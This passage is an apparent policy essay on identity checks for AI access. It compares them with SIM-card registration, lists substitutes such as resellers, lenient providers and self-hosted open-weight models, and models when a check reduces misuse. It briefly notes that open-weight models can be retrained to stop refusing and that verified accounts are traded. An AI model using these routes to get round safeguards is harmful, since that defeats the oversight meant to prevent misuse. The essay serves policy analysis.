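GSMA (2013), the trade association of mobile phone operators, reported no evidence that compulsory registration of prepaid SIM cards reduced crime. Britain, the Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand had considered it and rejected it. They did not publish their detailed assessments, but reports pointed to a lack of evidence that it would help investigators much. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) repeated the finding and added that results depend on local conditions, such as whether operators can verify identity documents.

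GSMA has an interest in this conclusion, because operators pay for registration and lose customers who cannot register. "No evidence that it reduces crime" also does not show that registration fails to reduce crime. Good studies may have found no effect, but it seems more likely that hardly anyone has done a good study, because governments usually impose registration on a whole country at once, leaving no comparison group.

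Mexico introduced mobile registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. According to Capacity Media's *Concerns voiced over Mexico's biometric mobile registry*, many customers had no identity document, others worried about privacy, and operators had little data to verify names against. The authorities and operators wrote off what they had spent. Biometric Update reports that the database leaked and ended up for sale on the black market. A GSMA representative claimed that the registry had driven crime up, but Mexico's drug war was escalating in those years, so the rise in crime is poor evidence against the registry.

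The same representative expected determined criminals to steal SIM cards, use foreign ones on roaming, or switch to internet apps. The AI equivalents are stolen API keys, resellers abroad and open-weight models. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that SIM registration in Pakistan led to a black market in unregistered cards and a rise in identity fraud. A person whose name is on a stranger's SIM card may have to answer to the police for the stranger's calls, much as an Indonesian villager might have to answer for somebody else's use of Claude.

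According to janemurdochcyber, a personal newsletter, Mexico's current law is its third attempt at SIM registration and calls for face scans, fingerprints and iris patterns. These would solve the problem of unverifiable names but would do nothing about foreign SIM cards, and another leak would be far worse because it would expose biometric data.

### What a blocked AI user can turn to

The substitutes for a checked AI model differ in how good they are and in who can see what the user does with them.

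| Substitute | How it compares with the checked model | What it asks of the user | Who can see misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial reseller | The same model, if the reseller is honest | Usually just payment | The reseller; the model's maker sees the requests but not the user |
| Company with lighter checks | Anything from equal to many months behind | An email address, phone number or card | That company |
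| Open-weight model on another company's servers | Months behind | An account with the host | The host, if it looks |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Months behind, and often a smaller model | Nothing | Nobody |

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so most people who want to use one will go through a hosting provider, which could in principle monitor them as OpenAI monitors its own users.

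Foreign providers are not always more lenient, as China's real-name rules show. But Chinese labs publish some of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone abroad can download without giving a name. Even a government that can make companies change their sign-up pages cannot recall a published model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against one. An American ban would have had little effect on copies already downloaded or on new releases from China.

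### How long a check protects a capability

An identity check can keep a capability from anonymous users only until a model available without one has the same capability. Any check at OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore be effective for no longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the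 gap would nearly double if Chinese labs stopped publishing their models.

The gap also grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days and always arrived 64 days behind, a frontier capability would stay unavailable in open models for 64 to 154 days, depending on when in the cycle it first appeared, and 109 days on average. Raschka's other examples, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo, suggest that real releases are less regular.

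Other measures give longer gaps. On the general index from Epoch AI, a research group, open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months for long tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The difference is probably because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities.

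The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on hacking, which is subject to the strictest checks, than on the general indexes. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic can give defenders roughly that much of a head start by letting vetted security teams use a new model first. That is long enough to find and fix many flaws, but not to replace the old equipment in a power station.

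But these gaps compare only what models can do, and a misuser also needs a model that will comply. Under normal safeguards, OpenAI's general model completes almost none of the advanced attack requests that its model for vetted users carries out. People can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. An older model that always complies may be more useful to a misuser than a newer one that usually refuses, so the head start that matters is the gap between the model for vetted users and the best open one.

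Some dangerous work no longer needs a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. Passport checks at American companies can no longer keep that ability from anyone. They also cannot restrict the many tasks that last year's models could do, including most of what a person with twenty questions would ask, so they matter most for the newest and hardest work.

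Identity checks may also affect the length of the gap. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and other labs of distilling Claude. If distillation helped Moonshot at all, weak checks on bulk access in 2025 and 2026 are part of the reason Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind. Linking accounts to stop distillation could then lengthen the gap and keep every other check useful for longer.

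The quality gap does not have to be large to keep people using models from providers that check identity. Chinese students and programmers pay resellers for Claude even though Chinese labs offer strong models at home, often for less, so they evidently think the difference is worth the trouble. Honest users with a deadline probably care more about quality than someone who needs one harmful answer, so a strict check may be most effective at retaining honest customers, who are not the people it was designed for.

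### Feeding a black market or thinning it out

People who distrust identity checks can cite Pakistan's SIM cards and the trade in verified Claude accounts. They argue that checks give criminals a product to sell, push users towards resellers who copy their prompts, and leave the AI company unable to see the people it most wanted to watch. They also argue that checks put poor people at risk, because poor people's identities are the cheapest to buy.

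Defenders of identity checks can point to Swedish cheques and the London streets. Most people who might misuse a model are not professionals. A bored teenager or an angry ex-husband will often stop if the next step is to photograph a passport, and would not know where to buy a Sumatran farmer's account. Anyone who does buy one has to deal with sellers, move money and keep the account open, and each step creates a record that an investigator might find. Such records allowed Anthropic to identify three labs behind their resellers.

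Both can be right about different people, so what matters is the proportions. Suppose that an AI company stops a share *p* of misuse by reading requests, before it introduces any identity check. The check makes a share *d* of misusers give up, and a share *m* move somewhere that stops only a share *q* of misuse. The others stay and are no easier to stop than before. The check reduces harm if

*d* (1 − *p*) > *m* (*p* − *q*).

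Closing a route reduces harm only if the harm avoided when some users give up exceeds the extra harm from those who move from a company that monitors for misuse to one that doesn't. Suppose the new company stops no misuse. If the old company stopped half of all misuse, more people must give up than move. If it stopped 80%, more than four people must give up for each one who moves. If it stopped 20%, more than one must give up for every four who move.

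An identity check helps most at a company that was catching little misuse, and it can do harm at one whose monitoring was excellent. After Britain banned gambling with credit cards, about three people reported switching to their own money for each one who turned to another kind of borrowing. If the ratio were the same in AI, the check would reduce harm as long as the company had been stopping less than about three-quarters of misuse. Gamblers are only loosely comparable to cybercriminals, though, and the ratio would surely be lower among professionals.

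The formula leaves out two effects. People who stay after showing a passport may behave better or be easier to catch, which favours the check. The loss of honest users who leave or cannot pass counts against it.

### What would settle the argument

AI companies could measure *d* and *m* better than any bank regulator has, because they can introduce a check gradually. A company could divide its flagged accounts at random, ask one half for identification now and the other half in three months, and compare them in the meantime. The British gambling evaluation and most SIM registries had no such comparison group. With 1,000 accounts in each half, the company could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in the share of users who leave. It could also track whether the same cards and devices reappear under new names.

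The AI company, though, can't tell a user who gives up from one who has downloaded an open-weight model. Companies that host such models would also have to publish their daily usage. Researchers could then use the Caribbean study's method to test whether usage rose most in the countries most affected by a new identity check, such as those where many people hold documents that the AI company does not accept. If usage rose equally everywhere, a popular new model would be the more likely cause.

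Outsiders can already collect prices for verified accounts and resold access. If these prices rise after an identity check is introduced and stay high, the check is making misuse more expensive. If they rise only briefly, that would suggest suppliers had adapted. A better model would also raise demand and prices, so a researcher would want to compare accounts that need verification with accounts that don't.

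The police hold the evidence on tracing, and it would be useful to know how often an AI company's identity record led them to the person responsible, and how often to a nominee or the victim of a theft. No government that requires SIM card registration appears to have published the equivalent figure for phones. AI companies could start counting with the first police request they answer, and would need to include cases in which a card payment or the text of the prompts had already identified the person.
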